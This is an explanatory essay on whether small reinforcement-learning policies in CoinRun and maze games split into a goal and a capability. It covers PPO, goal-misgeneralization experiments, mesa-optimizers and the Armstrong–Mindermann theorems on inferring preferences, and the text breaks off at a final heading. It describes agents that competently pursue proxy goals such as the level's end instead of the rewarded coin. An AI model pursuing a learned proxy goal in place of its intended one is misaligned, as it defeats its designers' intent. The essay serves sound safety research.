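# Do small neural policies split into a goal and a capability?

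## Policies, goals and what it would mean for them to split

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have discussed a failure they call goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent meets a situation unlike those it trained in, keeps its skill, and uses that skill to get to the wrong place. The term is based on the assumption that the agent has a goal and a separate capability for reaching goals, so that the goal can be wrong while the capability stays intact. The best-known examples are small neural networks that play simple video games, chiefly a platform game called CoinRun and a maze game. These networks are small enough for researchers to examine their internals and check the assumption.

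### How an agent learns

An agent's environment is whatever it interacts with. In a video game, the environment is the level together with its dynamics (the rules that determine what happens after each move). At every step, the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, a number that is nearly always zero in these games. A policy is the function that maps observations to action probabilities. In CoinRun and the maze, the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs 15 probabilities, one for each action the game software accepts.

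Textbooks usually treat the reward as the agent's goal, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the reward signal this way. The definition works as a statement of what the designer wants, but it assumes too much about the trained agent, because the reward is not one of the network's inputs. During training, the learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns pictures into actions. After training, the reward plays no part. If the trained network has a goal, that goal must be in the weights somehow, and it may differ from the reward.

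The CoinRun and maze agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is an actor-critic method, which means the learner has two kinds of output. The actor gives the action probabilities, so the actor is the policy. The critic gives one number, an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from this point on. Luck makes the total reward of an episode vary widely even when the agent plays in much the same way, as *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) explains for beginners. The raw total is therefore a poor training signal, so PPO compares each outcome with the critic's estimate.

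For a single step the comparison is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the move, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 (0.999 for these games). Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 when the character stands before a pit and 8 once it has landed on the far side. The jump earned no reward, but δ is about 2, so it went better than expected and the algorithm makes that jump more likely in future. PPO adds up such differences over a stretch of later steps, with less weight on the more distant ones, to get what the field calls the advantage of an action.

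What is particular to PPO is a brake on each update. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. The algorithm maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" means that any ρ outside the interval counts as the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, an action that had probability 0.30 and turned out well brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36, and one that turned out badly brings none once it falls below 0.24. Without some such limit, Schulman and colleagues warn, repeated updates on the same batch of play often change the policy destructively. The algorithm plays for a while, computes advantages, makes several passes of small changes, and plays again with the new policy. In the same passes it corrects the critic towards the rewards that actually came in, and it adds a small bonus for keeping the action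 probabilities spread out, so that the agent goes on exploring.

The actor learns from the critic during training, but afterwards it chooses moves without using the critic's estimates. Researchers can still read those estimates, which rate situations as better or worse. However, the actor and critic may rank situations differently, so the estimates may not reflect the agent's goal.

### What the network is made of

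Both sets of outputs come from a shared convolutional network, a design suited to images. Each layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, and produces a new stack. To make each new channel, the layer slides a small block of weights across the incoming channels and computes a weighted sum at every position. The picture has three channels (its red, green and blue values, 64 by 64 each), and later layers have more channels and coarser grids. The weights stay the same as the block slides, so each channel keeps the layout of the picture, and a high number near the top left of a channel reflects something near the top left of the screen. One channel might, for example, have high values wherever there is a wall.

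*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes one such network, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, which makes 32,768 numbers. These numbers are activations, which the network computes afresh for every picture, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. One can therefore interfere with a trained network either by altering its weights or by making an activation edit, which changes some of the activations while the network runs and leaves the weights as they are.

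These networks also have no memory, so the only input to each choice is the current picture. Unlike a person on an errand, a network of this kind cannot remember where it is going, so whatever keeps it on course has to be visible on the screen or fixed in the weights.

### Two games with a movable target

Agents trained on a handful of game levels tend to memorize them. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected that an agent could master ten levels of a game and fail on the eleventh, and that the common practice of testing agents on their training levels hid this. To fix this, they built CoinRun, a game in which a program generates as many levels as needed, so researchers can train agents on some and test them on others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) later described Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural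 Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. CoinRun was the first of these games, and the maze is another.

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, pits and enemies that pace back and forth, all of which kill the character on contact. The picture stays centred on the character. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

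In the maze game, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right through a randomly generated maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. One piece of cheese lies somewhere in the maze and is the only reward. The whole maze is on the screen, unlike the level in CoinRun.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned both games into tests of what an agent has learned to pursue. In CoinRun, they left the coin, worth 10 points, against the wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, then moved it to a random reachable spot for testing. In the maze, they changed the training instead, because the ordinary game scatters the cheese. They trained agents with the cheese always in the top-right corner, or within a region around it, and tested them with the cheese anywhere. The network that Mini and colleagues examined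 is one of these, trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

Agents trained on as many as 100,000 levels, so they could not rely on a memorized sequence of jumps or turns and had to acquire some general skill. The target's position, however, varied little or not at all. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward in every training level, and agents could not learn from training which one their designers intended. A proxy goal is a target that coincides with the rewarded one in training but differs from it in testing. Once the coin moves, an agent can no longer pursue both targets at once, and an observer can see which one it pursues.

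### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that skill and goal might generalize separately is older than these experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described trained networks that search through possible actions or plans and select those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is found by training, not written by a programmer. It does well on the training tasks but may differ from the intended objective elsewhere. They wrote that when a mesa-optimizer's objective differs in this way, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

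Their example is a maze in which every door is red and the reward is for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well. If the doors are then painted blue and some red objects are placed in the maze, the first agent goes to a blue door and the second to a red object, and both still navigate the maze well.

A mesa-optimizer splits into a goal and a capability by definition, since it consists of an objective and a search procedure that uses it. Hubinger and colleagues insisted that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be established from behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. They used a separate term, "behavioural objective", for the goal an observer would infer from what a system does, and conceded that even a brick has one in a trivial sense.

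In *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the same project, Mikulik (2019) represented the distinction with two axes. People usually describe robustness on a single scale, but Mikulik proposed scoring capabilities and alignment separately. A system that breaks down in a new situation and a system that competently achieves the wrong thing both score low on the single scale, though only the second is likely to do much damage. On this view, more robustness can be worse, because for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a strange situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik acknowledged that neither axis had an obvious measure, while the single scale can be measured by the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar situations.

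An early workshop abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "objective robustness failure" for the dangerous case, in which an agent placed in a new environment still acts competently but towards something other than what it was rewarded for. The full 2022 paper called this "goal misgeneralization", a term from Rohin Shah and colleagues, and distinguished it from capability failure, in which the agent stops acting competently towards anything. Langosco and colleagues' conference slides illustrate capability failure with a change of contrast, which leaves the level the same but corrupts the image the agent receives.

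Langosco and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning lets us distinguish capabilities from goals formally, because they roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function. I think the word "roughly" is important. Dynamics and reward are separate functions in the mathematics, but it doesn't follow that a network trained on both at once keeps them separate. Langosco and colleagues did not claim that it does. They said in the 2022 paper that they were not providing evidence about mesa-optimization, and they defined goal misgeneralization only by what an agent does. The vocabulary was first used for systems that have an internal objective by definition, but their definition applies it to networks without assuming anything about their internals.

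### Three things that "split" can mean

The claim that a policy splits into a goal and a capability may mean only that an observer can tell the two apart in the agent's behaviour across environments. Researchers can test for this behavioural split without examining the network's internals, by moving the target or redrawing the level and watching whether the agent keeps skilfully reaching the same kind of thing.

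An interventional split requires more, namely that something inside the network can be changed so that the agent competently pursues a different goal. Competence is required because it is easy to stop the mouse from reaching the cheese just by damaging the network. After the change, the mouse must still find its way round the walls to a different place.

A policy has a structural split if separate parts of the network's weights carry the goal and the capability. An interventional split does not imply a structural one. A single channel might encode the position of the cheese, so that one can edit it there, while the weights that produce and use that signal also handle corridors and dead ends. A structural split does not imply an interventional one either. Some weights might do nothing except direct the mouse to the cheese, so that deleting them leaves it wandering skilfully but aimlessly,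 yet there may be no way to set those weights that would send it anywhere else.

A car's navigation system is split in all three senses. It has a field for the destination and a route-finder that works for any destination, and the driver can change the destination without changing the route-finder.

Suppose a mouse chooses its moves from a table. The table has a row for every position in every possible maze, and each row gives the next step on the shortest path to the top-right corner. In any maze, the mouse takes the shortest path to that corner, wherever the cheese is. Its behaviour clearly shows a capability, solving mazes, and a goal, reaching the corner, so it has a behavioural split.

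But the corner is not written anywhere in the table, because every entry depends on both the walls and the destination. Changing a few entries makes the mouse get stuck or walk in circles in a few mazes. Sending it to the bottom-left corner would require working out nearly the whole table again, which amounts to training a new agent. Mirroring the picture before the mouse looks it up, and then mirroring the move that comes out, would send the mouse to the top-left corner, but this changes only the table's input and output. The mouse therefore fails the interventional test. It also fails the structural test, because the table doesn't have one part for finding routes and another for where to go.

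A network of 3.5 million parameters could not store such a table, because there are vastly more mazes than parameters. It has to reuse the same mechanisms from one maze to the next. Some of these might form a general route-finder with a replaceable destination, as in the car. They might equally be a large set of shortcuts, each with a built-in bias towards the top right, and the two designs could produce the same behaviour.

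## Behavioural tests in CoinRun, mazes and key-collecting levels

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues tested for a behavioural split using four altered Procgen environments. In each, they found agents that kept their skill but pursued a proxy goal, and the result held across several training runs with different random seeds.

### Running past the coin

After the coin was moved, the CoinRun agents generally ignored it. They still got past the obstacles and continued to the right-hand end of the level. "Move right" describes the actor's behaviour well, but the critic's estimates fit a different target.

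To see how easily training could correct the fault, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. They counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a goal failure, it reaches the end but misses the coin. They counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal failures on test levels, where the coin is in a random spot. The two rates therefore come from different sets of episodes, and an agent that died on a test level while heading for a displaced coin would count towards neither.

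Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and more randomization reduced them further. A small minority of training levels can thus affect which target an agent ends up with.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by measuring the rate at which agents would have collected an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts. The coin still influenced them somewhat, so "it pursues the right-hand end" is a good summary of their behaviour, though not an entirely accurate one.

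Another possible explanation, which Langosco and colleagues mention in their introduction, is that the agent didn't recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. If so, part of what failed was the agent's perception, which most people would count as a capability. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the agent recognized the coin and passed it by or never distinguished it from the background.

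### Cheese, gems and keys

The first maze experiment gave a similar result. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent, up to size 16. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues, because the corner was already an imperfect guide to the reward in training. Agents trained on intermediate regions had no single target, since both the cheese and the corner affected where they went. Mini and colleagues later studied this mixture in one network's choice of routes.

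Unlike both of these tests, which set an object against a place, the second maze experiment sets two objects against each other. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They left out mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and noted that it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The agent clearly saw something and navigated to it, so this result is harder to attribute to a failure to notice objects.

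*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined the gem test. The line and the gem were slightly different shades of yellow, so the study redrew both in pure colours. It also measured accidental contact by testing an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent seeking the red line would therefore touch the gem by chance fairly often, but far less than 89% of the time.

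The last of the 2022 environments has keys and chests. An agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The proxy in this case, collecting keys, is a means to the reward, and the agent had come to treat it as a goal in itself.

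### How few corrective levels are enough

The CoinRun result does not show what happens below 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three such tests as mazes of 13 by 13 squares and varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, where the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

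Rare distinguishing levels may fail to correct an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training gets only within some margin ε of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, this agent is within that margin too. This result, the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, but not whether training will produce it.

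With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents misgeneralized in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to correct the agents by changing how training picks its levels. They used the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy on a level θ:

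G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward, discounted for delay, and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the mouse could reach the cheese in ten steps but goes to the corner and stays there, its regret is close to 1. If the cheese is in the corner, its regret is 0. An adversary that looks for levels with high regret will therefore seek out the rare levels in which the mouse ignores the cheese. Their second theorem covers the ideal case. Some policy is optimal on every level, because the policy can see which level it is in, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any mix of levels it may meet later.

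Practical versions of the adversary store levels with high estimated regret and replay them, and the more advanced version also makes altered copies. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best score for each level, the copying method was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. With a cruder estimate of the best score, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests.

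Low reward on distinguishing levels, where the true goal and the proxy differ, could mean that an agent pursues the proxy or that it can't find its way. To tell these apart, the researchers also measured the agent's reward on levels where the two goals coincide, and what it would have earned on the distinguishing levels if the proxy had been the rewarded goal. In the corner and dish games, agents from every training mix did well where the goals coincide, and the proxy score rose where the true reward fell. For agents with the same network design and type of maze, changing a small share of the training levels altered where they went while they remained able to get there.

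However, the switch from one goal to the other could be partial. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up in the corner game on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents reached the cheese in part of the maze and missed it elsewhere, and a few missed it only at isolated positions. Whether such an agent seems to pursue the cheese or the corner therefore depends on where the cheese is.

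In the dish game, the agent's input is a stack of grids, one for each kind of thing in the maze. In the main experiments, though, six identical grids showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When the dish also had only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. How conspicuous an object is in the input therefore affects whether it becomes the goal, so it is hard to separate learning to see from learning what to pursue.

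### Choices between unfamiliar objects

An agent that has a goal should also choose consistently when its usual target is missing. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale than the gem experiment. Brown and Young trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different target. They trained 108 agents this way and another 190 with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

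They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been targets. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes in different mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

Training doesn't force these choices to be consistent. An agent might prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An agent's choices mostly follow a ranking, including for objects it has never seen.

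The rankings depended on the features of the training target and on the order of training. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. Overall, shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with their gem and line. Black, the colour of the walls, mattered least. Agents also kept preferences from earlier targets. One trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept a preference for blue things and for diamonds. When the first target was a red diamond, later training on red crosses strengthened the preference for red and produced only a weak preference for crosses.

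Brown and Young then tried to predict the rankings from the training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. The method gives each object a value v, the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. With objects a and b in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The values depend on ten hidden numbers, the latent variables. For each agent the method starts these at the same point and simulates training: it repeatedly adjusts them so that the probability of reaching the current target rises, up to a limit. A matrix, shared by all agents, determines how far training on one feature also raises or lowers the values of others. With two more shared settings this makes 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters.

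For example, if an agent is trained only on red crosses, the values calculated from Brown and Young's fitted numbers are about 0.57 for a blue cross and about −0.94 for a red diamond. In a maze with both, the agent should reach the blue cross first in 56% of episodes, the red diamond first in 12%, and neither in 32%.

Across all agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage was right for 77.3%. When Brown and Young fitted the method only on agents with one training stage, it could also predict the preferences of agents with two, though less accurately.

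This is better evidence for the goal half of the split than the 2022 experiments, because it covers many targets and predicts choices without any account of how the agents find their way. However, each figure is an average over 100 mazes, which could hide a strong effect of the walls on an agent's choice in a particular maze. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history. And the value of an object combines how much the agent favours it with how reliably the agent reaches it. When Brown and Young rescaled the results to remove the "neither" outcome, the method's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 79.0%.

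### Whether the separation runs both ways

In the experiments so far, agents keep their skill but lose the intended goal. If goal and capability are separate, some agents should also show the opposite failure in a new environment, still pursuing their old target but no longer good at reaching it.

Without such cases, a single scale might explain the results nearly as well as two. In training, a CoinRun agent practises crossing the level in every episode but gets no extra reward for telling the coin apart from the end of the level. Finding the coin may just be a less practised skill that fails first when conditions change. Agents would then vary on one scale from robust to broken, and "goal misgeneralization" would be the name for the middle of that scale.

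The change of contrast that Langosco and colleagues' slides give as an example of a capability failure doesn't settle this. It is only an illustration, with no measurement of where the failing agent was heading. The change also affects the coin as much as the saws, so it may damage the agent's ability to recognize its target as well as its ability to dodge. A clean case would need an agent that can no longer dodge but still recognizes its target.

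The CoinRun count could not have revealed one either. It covers capability failures on levels where the coin is usually at the right-hand end. An agent that falls into a pit halfway there may have been heading for the coin, for the end of the level, or for nothing in particular.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition makes the reverse case even harder to find, because a policy that loses enough of its skill no longer counts as having a goal. In a small grid world, they simulated a capability failure with a policy that moves at random until it reaches a memorized route, then follows that route to the goal. Their statistical test gave this policy about a 7% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 99.99% for a policy that walks efficiently to the wrong square.

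The later studies contain possible candidates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some keys-and-chests agents only on levels with many keys, and these agents did poorly when keys were scarce. They may still have been pursuing chests but lacked practice at finding keys, though the reward alone can't confirm that. Another training method had the adversary look for levels with low reward instead of high regret. In the corner game, about 80% of the levels it stored were ones that no agent could solve. Agents trained this way did badly on every kind of level, so they had at least failed to learn the skill. Brown and Young's "neither" outcome is just as ambiguous, because an agent that reaches no object may be unable to get to one or may not be pursuing either.

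The closest case is probably from the 2022 keys-and-chests levels. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top-right corner of the screen. Occasionally, an agent holding keys spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures, which was impossible, and left the remaining chests unopened. It seems to have kept a goal from training, collecting keys, and pursued it ineffectively. But Langosco and colleagues report this only as an occasional observation, and the agent's ability to navigate the maze may have been intact.

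A proper test could take a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in the maze and put it among unfamiliar obstacles, so that it often gets stuck. If its failed attempts still tended to head towards the cheese, wherever the cheese was, the mouse would have kept its goal despite losing skill. This test would score the direction of failed attempts, whereas the experiments described here mostly score whether the agent reaches its target. The mouse would still need enough skill for its attempts to have a direction, and some critics object that capability can only be scored relative to a goal.

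## What behaviour can and cannot determine: theorems and formal tests

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal but fail to recognize a coin away from the end wall. More tests may count against one explanation or the other, but either can always be revised to fit the results. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation cannot work out from that alone what the agent is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it.

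### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from the behaviour of an agent, usually a person, that seems to be pursuing it. Researchers have long known that several rewards can fit the same behaviour, a problem they call unidentifiability. Armstrong and Mindermann start from two kinds of unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described.

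Representational unidentifiability is harmless. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the cheese would do the same whether the cheese were worth 5 points or 10, and both rewards rank outcomes in the same order. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observer has seen too few environments. If the cheese is always in the corner, "get the cheese" and "reach the corner" explain the mouse's behaviour equally well until someone moves the cheese. Langosco and colleagues relate goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability, since the agent may not meet levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy until testing.

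But moving the cheese shows what the mouse wants only if the mouse is good at getting it. Otherwise, a mouse that walks to the empty corner may want the cheese and be bad at finding it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a further kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be making mistakes. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove it.

### One policy, many planners

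Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it covers everything that comes between wanting something and acting, including skill, ignorance and bias. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π.

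In the terms used for CoinRun, the planner is the capability and the reward is the goal.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no reward function.

In a miniature version, there are only two rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and two policies, one that gets the coin and one that goes to the end. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are four planners and eight planner-reward pairs. Four of these pairs produce the policy that goes to the end, two with the reward for the end and two with the reward for the coin. Observing that policy therefore leaves the reward as uncertain as before.

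An idealized CoinRun policy, "go right", gets past the saws and pits and continues to the right-hand end wherever the coin is. At least four very different planner-reward pairs produce this policy. The last column of the table gives the policy each planner would produce if its reward were replaced with "get the coin".

| Planner | Reward | What the agent is doing, on this account | With "get the coin" as the reward |
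|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Rightward progress | Wants to go right and succeeds | Gets the coin |
| Minimizer | Minus rightward progress | Wants to go left and does the opposite | Avoids the coin |
| Planner that ignores its reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing | Goes right |
| Maximizer that recognizes coins only at the end wall | The coin | Wants the coin and looks for it in the wrong place | Goes right, as before |

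If the agent's goal is to maximize rightward progress, its behaviour is goal misgeneralization. If the agent has the intended goal of reaching the coin but recognizes the coin only at the end wall, it lacks a capability. The agent would behave the same way in every level under both accounts, so no new level could decide between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so when the negative planner (here, the minimizer) receives the negative reward, the minus signs cancel and the policy is unchanged. The sign still matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. For example, an assistant that took the agent to want minus rightward progress would carry it to the left.

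To measure this danger, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Everitt and colleagues. If Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π under reward R, then for every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. If it has no idea which reward function is right, it cannot guarantee a loss below that level.

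The last column of the table matters more for small networks. The four pairs all imply the same behaviour from the agent, but they imply different outcomes if its reward changed. An interventional split is a claim about such a change, so observing the unaltered policy can't establish it, though changing something inside the network might.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

When several theories fit the same facts, people usually apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that Occam's razor, applied this way, doesn't single out the intended pair, the one people would judge a reasonable account of the agent.

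Suppose someone has written the shortest program for the intended pair. One more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy π. Another short instruction turns the policy into the planner that returns π whatever the reward, which they write p_π. Its partner, a reward of zero everywhere, costs almost nothing to write down. For every compatible pair (p, R), then,

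K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K is complexity and c is the small cost of the added instructions. The pair that ignores reward is always within c of the simplest pair there is.

A similar construction puts all the skill in the goal, whereas the pair that ignores reward puts it all in the capability. In this construction, the reward is 1 for whatever action the policy would take and 0 for every other action, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. In CoinRun, this reward function would have to contain the timing of every jump over a saw, while the planner would only pick the largest of 15 numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe mixtures that use one construction in some situations and the other elsewhere. Behaviour and simplicity together therefore don't determine how a policy divides into a goal and a capability.

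Reversing both signs adds even less complexity, because it takes only two minus signs. So the intended pair and its negative are nearly equal in complexity, although their rewards are opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that, for people, the intended pair is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the exact size of every human bias. In anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and within one person. These arguments are much weaker for a small network that plays CoinRun, whose intended pair may be quite simple, so the near-tie is the more important result for such a network.

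### Objections and replies

Even a small difference in length may be enough to separate the pairs. Suppose that the shortest way to write the go-right policy is to write a route-finder and a reward for rightward progress. The pair that ignores reward must then contain both, plus something more, so it is longer. Simplicity priors commonly halve the weight of a theory for every extra bit of program, so an extra 20 bits would make this pair about a million times less likely. On this view, Occam's razor would pick out the intended pair whenever that pair was the shortest.

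A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) raised a related worry in the reports published with the paper. The referee noted that being within a constant of the simplest pair is a weak result if the constant is large, because the number of pairs within that distance grows exponentially with the constant. The referee also objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that the intended pair is complex. The later version of the paper states that claim as a conjecture.

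The choice of programming language limits what we can conclude from a small difference in complexity. The complexity of the same object in two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the intended pair. Another language could favour the pair's negative. They restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short, and admit that this term has no settled definition. If only two minus signs separate an agent that wants to go right from one that wants to go left, the choice of language may determine which is simpler.

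Penalizing running time as well as length does not rule out every degenerate pair. To choose among 15 actions, the planner that picks the highest immediate reward has to query the reward function 15 times, and each query runs the whole policy, so a measure that penalizes slow programs should count against it. But the planner that ignores reward runs the policy only once and avoids this penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other degenerate pairs can avoid it too if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then find the policy in the code and run it directly.

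Another NeurIPS referee complained that the paper had no experiments, and pointed out that existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning perform well enough without finding the true reward. That is a fair defence of those methods if the aim is to copy someone's performance, but a weaker one if the question is whether an agent has a goal that it could keep in new conditions or exchange for another.

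People who want to satisfy an agent's preferences, or replace its goal, will act differently depending on which pair they accept. In physics, the equivalent choice doesn't matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post about the same result, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data could separate the two theories, and either would predict equally well.

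### Whether seeing the algorithm helps

So far the observer has seen only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who can also read the program that produces it. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, a hand that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, giving up the hand, but she calls, matching his bet.

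She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she probably will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Reading Alice's program could distinguish them. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Changing "above" to "below" in the first version would make Alice try to lose while still judging her cards just as well. A program like this has an interventional split that is visible in the code.

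This works because the program's variables have accurate names, such as "cards" and "chance of winning". Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the conclusion fails if the variables don't mean what they appear to mean. The activations of a CoinRun network have no names, so researchers have to establish by experiment that a channel tracks the coin, and then that the network uses the coin as a target rather than, say, a landmark. Access to the internals provides evidence that the policy alone can't, but that evidence still needs interpretation.

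### Normative assumptions

People judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and these judgements often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this is possible only because people share "normative assumptions" that they did not derive from observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, so they choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random. This rules out the minimizer, which chooses the actions that score worst on its own reward function. But the assumption leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat the same mistake, because the method interprets the mistake as a preference.

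The behavioural tests in CoinRun and the maze rely on similar assumptions. To conclude that a CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, one has to assume that if it can dodge saws, it can also recognize a coin, or at least that this is more plausible than a blind spot for coins away from the wall. The assumption may well be right, and evidence from inside the network could support it. But moving the coin can't establish it, because interpreting the result requires the same assumption.

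### Agents and devices

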